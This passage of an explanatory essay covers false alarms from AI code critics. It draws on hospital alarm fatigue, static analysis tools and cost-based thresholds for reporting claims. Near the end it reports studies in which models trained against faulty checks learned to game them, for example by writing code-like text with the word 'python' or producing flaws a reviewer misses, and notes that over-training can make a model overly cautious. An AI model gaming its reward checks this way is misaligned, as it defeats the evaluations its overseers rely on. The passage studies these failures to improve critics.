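The other 76% of these second reviews led to no substantial downgrade, but not all of those critiques were hallucinations. The 76% also includes any true criticism too small to lower the rating much, and any serious one that the reviewer wrongly dismissed. The researchers found they could improve on this by starting with critiques that scored highly on their reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. Those critiques were more likely to catch a problem and less likely to contain a hallucination.

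Testing whether critiques lead people to correct decisions requires answers whose quality is known. McAleese and colleagues used difficult programming-contest problems, paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and showed contractors a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques produced a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant.

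The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs. They sampled many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. They also used an early version of the critic, without the later search procedure. The result is therefore weak evidence about current critics, which are much better at finding bugs and can often run the code.

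Critiques can also change many choices in both directions and still have an average effect near zero. If, out of a hundred choices, they corrected ten wrong ones and turned eight right ones wrong, accuracy would rise by only two points even though eighteen choices changed. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but their contest experiment doesn't show how often this happened.

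Convincing explanations make such mistakes more likely because people, even the experts in Recchia and colleagues' tests, are poor at spotting errors in them. Acting on a false claim can also introduce a flaw. The one completely wrong report in curl's November scan had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. curl's maintainers know the code well and noticed the error, but less experienced readers might have applied the patch.

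A team can use its own test set to measure how often critiques mislead readers. It can ask each reader for a verdict before and after showing the critique, then count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately. The set needs enough sound answers to show the effect of false alarms, and the readers should have about as much time and knowledge of the material as the people who will use the critic. Asking for a first verdict makes readers examine the whole answer before the critique directs their attention to particular parts, so the results may look better than they would in ordinary use.

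## Alarm fatigue in hospital monitoring and static analysis

Each false alarm takes time to check, and a long run of them can change how people treat the next alarm, even a true one. Critic models are too new for there to be much evidence of this effect, but hospitals and programmers have worked with unreliable automatic alarms for decades. Hospital bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crosses a limit. Programmers use static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and warn of possible bugs.

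### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is attending to other things while it is silent. Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction in research on warnings in the early 2000s. A nurse complies by going to the bedside when the monitor beeps, and relies on it by staying away when it doesn't. The reader of a critique complies by looking into a claim, and relies on the critic by skimming the parts of the answer it didn't mention.

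Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a second display for faults. False alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, while misses appeared to weaken only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did. One plausible reason is that an operator sees every false alarm but may never notice a miss.

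Researchers call the loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984). People don't usually stop responding altogether, though. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none. These laboratory results show causation, because the experimenters controlled how reliable the alarms were, but students who ignored an alarm put nobody at risk.

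Probability matching would have a large effect on the value of a critic. The share of flaws that readers act on is:

flaws acted on = recall × response rate

Suppose one critic has a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%, and another has a recall of 60% and a precision of 80%. If readers followed up on a share of each critic's claims equal to its precision, they would act on 27% of the flaws with the first critic and 48% with the second. The second critic would find a third fewer flaws, but readers would fix nearly twice as many. This assumes that readers choose which claims to follow up on without regard to their content. Readers who can tell good claims from bad ones will do better.

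### How many hospital alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

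Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia. Movement could look like a dangerous rhythm. In one case, six of the seven available ECG leads (views of the heart's electrical activity) appeared to show one, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The researchers suspected the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth.

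A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One patient set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged, because the heartbeat's signal was weak in six leads and the monitor didn't make full use of the seventh. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, the false-alarm rate for everyone else would still be about 80%. Another patient had a heart rate of around 130 to 135 and an alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

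Many true alarms also required no action, much like a critic's nitpicks. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. In 334 of these cases, all in one patient, an implanted device stopped the episode. Of the other 3,527 alarms, only 12 (about 1 in 290) were true and lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so a hospital can't turn this alarm off.

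Drew and colleagues also describe a death that made the news in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Measuring how often this happens requires data on how staff respond to alarms.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, put cameras in the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window after an alarm of a potentially critical type sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. An alarm counted as non-actionable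 if it was false, or true but called for no intervention or consultation.

| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within (minutes) | Three quarters answered within (minutes) | Modelled response time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
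| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response times rise steadily, although the differences between the middle and highest groups weren't statistically significant. On the ward, the observed median didn't rise steadily, but the slowest quarter of responses took much longer after 80 or more alarms. An average would hide this pattern, and the slowest responses are the most likely to harm a patient.

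These results show an association, and nurses may have been slower because they were busier or because they had just checked a patient whose monitor kept sounding. The sample was too small to adjust for such differences. The nurses may also have judged correctly that a particular patient's alarms meant little. Only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms were actionable, so most of the response times are for alarms that needed no response. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a follow-up with similar figures, in which nurses took more than ten minutes on average and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable.

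Evidence from emergency departments suggests a much smaller effect. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. A one-second increase in confirmation time was associated with 128 more alarms an hour for high-severity alarms and 4.8 more for low-severity ones.

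The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If these relationships held at higher volumes, doubling that load would add about one second to the response time for urgent alarms and 25 seconds for the others. Staff in these departments seem to keep responding quickly to urgent alarms when overloaded, which is possible only because the monitor marks alarms by severity. Confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient, so the two sets of response times aren't directly comparable.

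*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* says that evidence is lacking on how strongly alarm load is linked to alarm fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure the fatigue. The Swedish results and those from the children's hospital don't show how strong the link is, since neither group of researchers assigned staff to receive more or fewer alarms.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and the response damages organs. It is easier to treat early but hard to recognise. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The resulting alerts resemble a critic's verdicts more closely than a heart monitor's alarms do, because they come from a statistical model that combines many pieces of evidence, and they prompt a clinician to take a second look.

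In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model gave alerts in 18% but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight of them to find one case (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

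Clinicians were already treating many of the cases it did find. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and hadn't received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Similarly, a critic adds little by correctly pointing out a flaw that the reader has already noticed.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same recall.

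The proportion of correct alerts depended heavily on the definition of "correct". If sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, clinicians would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. If sepsis at any later point in the stay was enough, the figure was 4 to 8. Suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

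Precision depended on prevalence here too. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new model raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis and had a precision of 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, it raised false alarms for 12% but had a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital can't safely copy another's.

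Wong, Otles and colleagues wrote that the old model's alerts created a large burden of alert fatigue. They counted alerts and missed cases but did not measure changes in how staff responded. Their results and those of the 2026 validation show how often the model is wrong, but not whether its errors make clinicians slower to act on a correct alert.

### Trials of alarm reduction

If too many alarms cause harm, removing some should help, or at least do no damage. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. Earlier observations had found that 52% of these alarms were false.

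The researchers randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to use either fewer alarms or none, and randomised the month in which each ward changed. Before the trial, a committee of hospital managers and clinicians had decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days.

On wards that reduced their alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00, just inside the committee's margin. On wards that aimed to eliminate alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so a meaningful increase remains possible. Patients on those wards reported that their sleep was less disturbed.

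Because the researchers assigned the wards at random, the trial is evidence about the effects of reducing alarms, but many wards didn't follow their assignment, which weakens that evidence. Alarm use was within the target range in 22 of 45 months on the reduced-alarm wards, and at zero in 29 of 45 months on the others. Poor adherence makes the groups more alike, which makes it easier to conclude that reducing alarms is safe. The trial's main outcome was falls, so it doesn't show whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster.

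Other methods are meant to remove only the useless alarms. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a non-randomised study in which changing the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety. Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm could remove even more. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. However, waiting would also delay the alarm for every real emergency.

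Training staff leaves most of the alarms in place. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit and compared that unit with three others. After 15 days, its response times had fallen by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. This is weak evidence that the checklist caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign units at random and charge nurses also gave reminders. Some of the other units' results, including the mean and standard deviation of one response time, are also identical to the last digit before and after, which would be surprising in two separate sets of measurements.

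### Why programmers ignore static analysis tools

Static analysis tools have to consider every path a program might take, so they often warn about paths that can't occur. For example, a tool may report a possible division by zero because it can't detect that an earlier function has already rejected zero.

Coverity, one of the first widely sold static analysis tools, began as a Stanford research project. Its developers described their experience with customers in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010). They found that when more than about 30% of warnings were false, users began to dismiss true warnings they didn't understand, which lowered their opinion of the tool and made the next dismissal easier. The first few warnings mattered most, because users were likely to reject the tool if all of them were false. The company aimed for less than 20% false warnings in its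 established checks, and usually accepted missing some real bugs to achieve this. The 30% figure is a rule of thumb based on one vendor's experience with its customers, not on an experiment.

Johnson and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* False positives and poor presentation were both barriers to using the tools. Developers wanted a warning to explain what was wrong and how to fix it. This fits Coverity's experience that developers treat a true warning they don't understand as if it were false.

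*Tricorder* (Sadowski et al., 2015) describes a Google system that shows warnings from many separate checks during code review. The paper calls a warning an effective false positive if the developer chooses not to act on it. This includes a warning about a real bug that the developer doesn't understand, but not a mistaken warning that leads to a welcome improvement. Google expects each check shown in code review to keep its effective false positives below 10%. Developers can mark a warning as not useful, and the Tricorder team can switch off a check that attracts too many complaints.

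A warning's timing can matter as much as its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways the company used the tool Infer. At first, Infer analysed the code in bulk and developers received lists of bugs, almost none of which they fixed. When Infer instead commented on new changes during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the bugs it reported, although the analysis and its false positive rate were the same.

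Distefano and colleagues explain that a warning during review reaches the developer who wrote the code while they still have it in mind. But this was a change in company practice, not a randomised comparison, and the bugs also differed. The bulk lists covered existing code, which may have run for years without visible trouble, while the later comments concerned code still under review. Timing probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

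### Filtering static warnings with a language model

A newer approach is to have a language model discard a static analysis tool's false warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 433 warnings from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The warnings concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Tencent's staff had confirmed 105 as real bugs and 328 (76%) as false alarms. The true rate of false alarms was above 90%, but the sample's was lower because the researchers had to leave out many warnings for which the surrounding code was missing.

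At Tencent, a developer must check each of these warnings, and a second person checks any that the developer dismisses. Five staff members told the researchers that each check takes about ten minutes. At that rate, the 433 warnings would take about 127 hours, including the second checks.

Simply asking a language model whether each warning was real worked poorly, with an accuracy of 40% to 55%. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to work out which conditions would have to hold for the bug to occur, then has the model check whether the program could ever meet them. Its accuracy was 93% or 94% with all four models tested, but they made different trade-offs:

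| Model used in LLM4PFA | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Precision of what remains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 94% | 83% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the warnings are false. An older detector, LineVul, reached 76% accuracy by calling every warning false, which would have discarded all 105 bugs.

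With Claude Opus 4, the filter would leave about 112 warnings and cut checking time from 127 hours to about 22. It would also discard about 13 real bugs, or one for every eight hours saved. None of the four models reached the 90% recall that the researchers say companies expect. With only 105 bugs, Claude's 88% can't be distinguished from 90%, but GPT-4o's 75% is clearly lower. Du and colleagues conclude that people still need to check some warnings, and suggest using the filter to replace one of the two rounds. If it replaced the second, a real bug would be lost only if the developer dismissed it and the filter also discarded it.

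The filter would probably be less precise in everyday use. If only 10% of warnings were real and the error rates stayed the same, the precision with Claude would fall from 83% to about 62%. The error rates might also change. The warnings that every method got wrong were in functions 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements, so the filter is least reliable on code that people would also find hard to check.

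Du and colleagues add that the model's explanations cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3, even when partly inaccurate. They don't say how they measured the 3 minutes. A reader who accepts an explanation without checking it would also finish sooner, so a team should measure whether the decisions are still correct before relying on this saving.

### Lessons for critics

Google's definition is based on the user's judgement, and a team can apply it to a critic by recording which claims people act on. However, a false claim that persuades someone to make a change does not count as an effective false positive. Fluent critics may persuade people of false claims more often than static analysis tools do, so someone should also check whether a sample of the accepted claims was true.

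Google can switch off one bad check without affecting the others. A critic isn't divided into separate checks, but its builder can have it label each claim by type, such as naming, error handling or security, and track precision for each type. The builder can then suppress the types that readers keep rejecting. An overall rate isn't enough for this, because precision can vary widely by type. In the heart monitor data, some types of alarm were mostly true and others almost always false. A type that is often wrong may still be worth keeping if it occasionally catches something disastrous, as with ventricular tachycardia alarms.

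Facebook's experience suggests giving a critique to the author while the work is still fresh. But a critic that comments too early, on half-written code, will report problems that the author was about to fix. Such reports are like monitor alarms that stop by themselves within 30 seconds.

Coverity's experience also suggests putting the most certain claims first, especially for new users. Severity labels should help readers, as they seem to help staff in Swedish emergency departments, but only if the labels are accurate. If a critic presents minor matters as security risks, as CriticGPT did with the file function, readers can't use its labels to decide what to check first.

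### Where the comparison breaks down

From a monitor's tone alone, a nurse can judge an alarm by little more than how often it has been right before. A critic gives an argument, so its reader can judge each claim on its content. A critic with 50% precision could therefore be quite usable if its false claims are easy to recognise. It could also be worse than a monitor with the same precision, because a false claim can come with a persuasive argument. Stenberg received both easily recognised and persuasive false reports at curl, and the persuasive ones took far longer to reject.

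Fatigue may therefore lead readers of critiques not only to respond late or not at all, as tired nurses do, but also to accept claims without checking them, particularly if the critic offers a ready-made fix. Response times and dismissal rates wouldn't reveal this, because these readers would respond quickly and dismiss few claims.

Critics also change faster than monitors. The security reports that curl received, for example, improved greatly within a year. People who respond to a critic based on its past reliability could keep ignoring it after it improves, or keep trusting it after an update makes it worse. Reporting the current version's precision on recent work might help readers adjust.

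A team can test for alarm fatigue among its own reviewers instead of relying on hospital data. It can randomly assign reviewers to critiques with many or few false claims for several weeks, then show everyone the same set of true and false claims. If the reviewers who saw many false claims dismiss more of the true ones than the other group does, the false claims have caused a cry-wolf effect. If they accept more of the false ones, they have become less careful.

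## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Every critic has an operating point, the balance it strikes between missed flaws and false alarms. The critic's builder sets it by choosing the confidence level required to report a problem. That level should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a rule in their December 2025 post on OpenAI's code reviewer.

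### A rule for single claims

They want the reviewer to report findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The verification cost isn't multiplied by a probability, because the reader has to check the claim whether or not it is true. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is correct, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the checking cost, and *F* the further cost if it is false. The critic should show the claim if:

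*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a claim takes 5 minutes to check, and a false one costs another 10 minutes in lost concentration and needless edits. The thresholds are then:

| Saving if the claim is right | Show the claim above |
|---|---:|
| 6 minutes (a trifle) | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 60% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |

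At 50% confidence, a claim about a 60-minute bug saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes, but a claim about the trivial problem loses an average of 0.6 minutes even at 90% confidence. The critic should never mention a problem that is worth no more than the time it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

The threshold applies to each claim a critic makes, not to its average precision. A critic that shows every 60-minute bug with more than a 21% chance of being real will have a precision well above 21%, because many of its claims will be more certain than that. A critic with good average precision can also make some claims that take more time than they save. In Kumar and colleagues' test on real code changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 made more claims than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 30% of the extra claims matched a known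 issue. Given the times above, claims that are right 30% of the time are worth showing only if the problems they identify are worth more than 40 minutes each.

Checking can take much longer than 5 minutes. In a talk about the OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment looked wrong but an hour of investigation showed it was right. If every check took an hour, a 60-minute bug would never be worth reporting. A script that reproduces the bug might cut the check to one minute, which would lower the threshold to 16% for a 60-minute bug and 69% for the trifle.

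### Confidence and severity

The rule needs to know how likely each claim is to be right and how much time it would save. The output format in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) has fields for both, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority from 0 to 3. The guide's sample script for GitHub prints these numbers in each comment but doesn't filter on them. A team that wanted to filter would first have to decide how many minutes a claim at each priority level would save.

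Some products use a single cut-off instead. The plugin described in Anthropic's *Code Review* posts only findings that score at least 80 out of 100 for confidence, unless the user changes the setting. On GitHub, OpenAI's Codex reviewer flags only the two highest priority levels. If the plugin's scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 80% would suit problems worth about 9 minutes, given the figures above. It would also discard a 60-minute bug at 60% confidence, even though reporting it would save 27 minutes on average. A cut-off based only on priority lets through any claim that sounds serious, however doubtful.

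Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that claims with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Models' raw scores often aren't calibrated. According to *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer review, models avoid the low confidence scores that human reviewers sometimes give. Changing the prompt also moved nearly 27% of GPT-5's scores from 4 down to 3. A team can correct for poor calibration by checking a sample of claims at each confidence level. If only 40 of 100 claims with a stated confidence of 80% are right, the team should treat a stated 80% as 40%.

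It also matters when the costs enter the process. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, had four models review 720 code patches, half of which failed their tests. Each model estimated the chance that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. One prompt said that the two kinds of error cost the same. Another said that accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one, and told the model to reject at a failure probability of 1/11, or about 9%. (This is the threshold above with no checking cost.)

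Both prompts used the same patches, so the estimates should have been the same too. But they shifted by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but three of the four models shifted by more than that. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the threshold itself as its estimate 37 times.

The distorted estimates led to bad decisions. Each issue in the test had one good patch and one bad one, so rejecting everything would cost 1 unit per issue. The models' own decisions under the ten-to-one prompt cost between 1.4 and 3.7. When Kudum and colleagues took the estimates from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 9% threshold in code, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. Builders should therefore ask the critic for a probability without mentioning costs and apply the costs afterwards. Even with this method, none of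 the four models did better than rejecting everything, because their estimates rarely justified accepting a patch.

### When false alarms affect later claims

The 10 minutes in the example cover only the time immediately lost to a false alarm. If false alarms also make readers less responsive, as in alarm fatigue, *F* should include the value of the true claims those readers later ignore.

Suppose each false alarm makes a reader one percentage point less likely to act on each of the next 50 true claims, and each of those claims is worth an hour. That adds 0.01 × 50 × 60 = 30 minutes, so *F* rises from 10 minutes to 40, and the threshold for a 60-minute bug rises from 21% to 45%. I made up the one percentage point, and the real figure for critics is unknown. But the calculation shows that even a slight loss of trust can outweigh the time spent on the false alarm itself.

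### Comparing whole settings

A team without reliable confidence scores can compare two settings of a critic on a test set and work out how much worse a missed flaw must be than a false alarm to justify the stricter setting. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked work with or without a detailed trace of the steps behind it. Out of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the trace reduced missed flaws from 7 to 0 but increased false alarms from 195 to 300. It added 105 false alarms and prevented 7 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

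That ratio depends on prevalence. If the error rates stayed the same but only 10% of the items were flawed, the trace would add 189 false alarms and prevent 1.4 misses, so a miss would have to be 135 times as bad as a false alarm to break even. A team that calculates its break-even ratio on a balanced test set will make its critic far too strict for ordinary work, where flaws are rarer.

Jin and Chen's results for GPT-4o on one benchmark imply a similar ratio. When asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted 0 buggy programs instead of 19, but rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each miss prevented, though the benchmark's faulty labels make the exact figure unreliable.

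### What an F-score hides

Many evaluators pick the setting with the best F-score instead. Following the definition in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019), F<sub>β</sub> can also be written in terms of counts:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × true claims / (β² × real flaws + all claims)

In this formula a missed flaw counts β² times as much as a false alarm, so F<sub>2</sub> treats one miss as being as bad as four false alarms. This looks like a ratio of costs, but maximising F<sub>β</sub> doesn't produce a threshold based on costs. Adding a claim that has a chance *p* of being right adds (1 + β²)*p* to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. That raises the score only if:

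*p* > F<sub>β</sub> / (1 + β²)

The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half of the best F1 the critic can achieve. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for calibrated probabilities. A critic whose best F1 is 0.6 should report every claim that is more than 30% likely to be correct. If its best F1 is 0.2, the cutoff is 10%. The weaker critic therefore reports claims that are less likely to be correct, even though its readers' time is worth just as much.

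A single score does little harm when one critic has both better precision and better recall than another, but it hides the trade-off when each is better at one. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares configurations of its own review tool, which had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, with two noisier configurations of Claude Code (precision 7–8%, recall 23–29%). Every configuration of the tool has a higher F<sub>1</sub> than both Claude Code configurations, but the F<sub>2</sub> ranges overlap (roughly 0.13–0.22 for the tool and 0.16–0.19 for Claude Code).

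Costs make the choice easier to see. At the top of each range, the noisy reviewer would find 9 more of every 100 known flaws and make about 300 more unmatched claims. If all of those were false and cost 15 minutes each, each extra flaw would cost more than eight hours of readers' time. That might be acceptable for a payment system but not for an internal dashboard. (Some of the unmatched claims are probably real flaws missing from the benchmark's list, so the true cost would be lower.)

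Precision on its own is even easier to misread. A builder can raise it by deleting doubtful claims, but precision doesn't show how many of the deleted claims were real. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) recommends always reporting the error rate of the deletions alongside precision.

### The case for precision first

A critic is only useful if people pay attention to it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because they are impractical, and that people will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They therefore accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for accurate, useful comments and developers' trust. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a reviewer at Meta whose builders also designed its prompts mainly for precision.

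False claims can also lead to wrong decisions, which may be far worse than losing 10 minutes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated factual accuracy with various kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgement, or its evidence and reasoning, did worse than people without help. Showing only search results avoided this harm, but it also didn't help when the model was right.

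The precision-first argument is weakest on the size of the effect. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance an opinionated guess, and their post doesn't compare how many developers kept using a noisy version and a quiet one. A critic that comments less also carries a risk, because people may take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that developers had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. Each missed flaw does more harm when people check the code less carefully themselves.

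OpenAI's compromise is to let users choose the balance between precision and recall. Users can tell the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between, and a team can set different instructions for different parts of its code. Narrow requests seem to work better than a general demand for more findings, which could easily create noise. In tests described in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026), reviewers that had the team's specific rules caught 98% of the rule violations they were supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for a reviewer without them.

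### The case for recall first

If a flaw could be catastrophic, even a very doubtful claim may be worth checking. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) makes this argument for security, where a missed vulnerability can lead to a data breach and a false alarm only adds review work. With *V* and *F* as before, if missing a vulnerability would mean losing 100 hours, any claim with more than a 0.25% chance of being right is worth showing.

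The rule doesn't account for limits on readers' time. At 0.25%, a team would check 400 claims for each real vulnerability. That takes over 33 hours even at 5 minutes per claim, and curl's maintainers needed far longer than that per report. When a team can't check everything, checking a doubtful claim leaves less time for better ones, so the critic should rank its claims by expected benefit per minute of checking.

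A quick second check reduces the false alarms that come with high recall. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being right, which is too low to show even for a 60-minute bug. If an automatic check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a claim that passes has a 50% chance of being right and is worth showing. Anthropic's commercial reviewer uses this kind of check. Its agents search for bugs in parallel, then a verification step filters out false positives.

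The second check should use different evidence from the first. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a supposed vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single empirical test then showed that the vulnerability didn't exist.

A strict critic's apparent false alarms can also be correct, as many were in Farrag's audit. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a similar result for proofs that a benchmark had marked as correct. When GPT-5 mini or a stronger model rejected such a proof under a strict checking procedure, it had usually found a real, critical error. Many of the smaller models' rejections were unfounded, so this strictness is wasteful unless the critic is strong.

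### Checks used in training

Trębacz and colleagues prioritize recall when the critic's output goes to a training process. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No person reads the check's complaints, so false alarms don't take up anyone's attention, and Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive checks acceptable.

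*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic and deliberately added errors to the check that graded their answers. When the check rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as one trained with a perfect check. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect check.

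In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot. This makes a precise critic with low recall a poor training check. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models that checked answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, though nearly all their flags were right. A human reader might welcome so few false alarms, but training on those verdicts would reward about nine in ten wrong answers.

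A check can also be too strict. If it rejects every answer to a task, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs written by language models, found that 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task. Gupta and Joshi also cite a check that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. An average would hide how much more often this check withholds reward for correct answers to the hardest problems. *OS-Themis* (2026) recommends first recognising enough good work for the model to keep learning, and only then accepting that the check will miss some of it to avoid rewarding failures.

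Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both training and human review may fail at both. A training check can use extra information about the task, so it can enforce exact instructions. A deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended, and an over-sensitive one would report many violations of requirements nobody had set. A model trained too hard to satisfy the reviewer may also become overly cautious or write in a stylised way that frustrates users. Such a model would probably also learn to produce the flaws its reviewer misses, and the same reviewer would miss them again after deployment.

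### The missing experiment on human feedback

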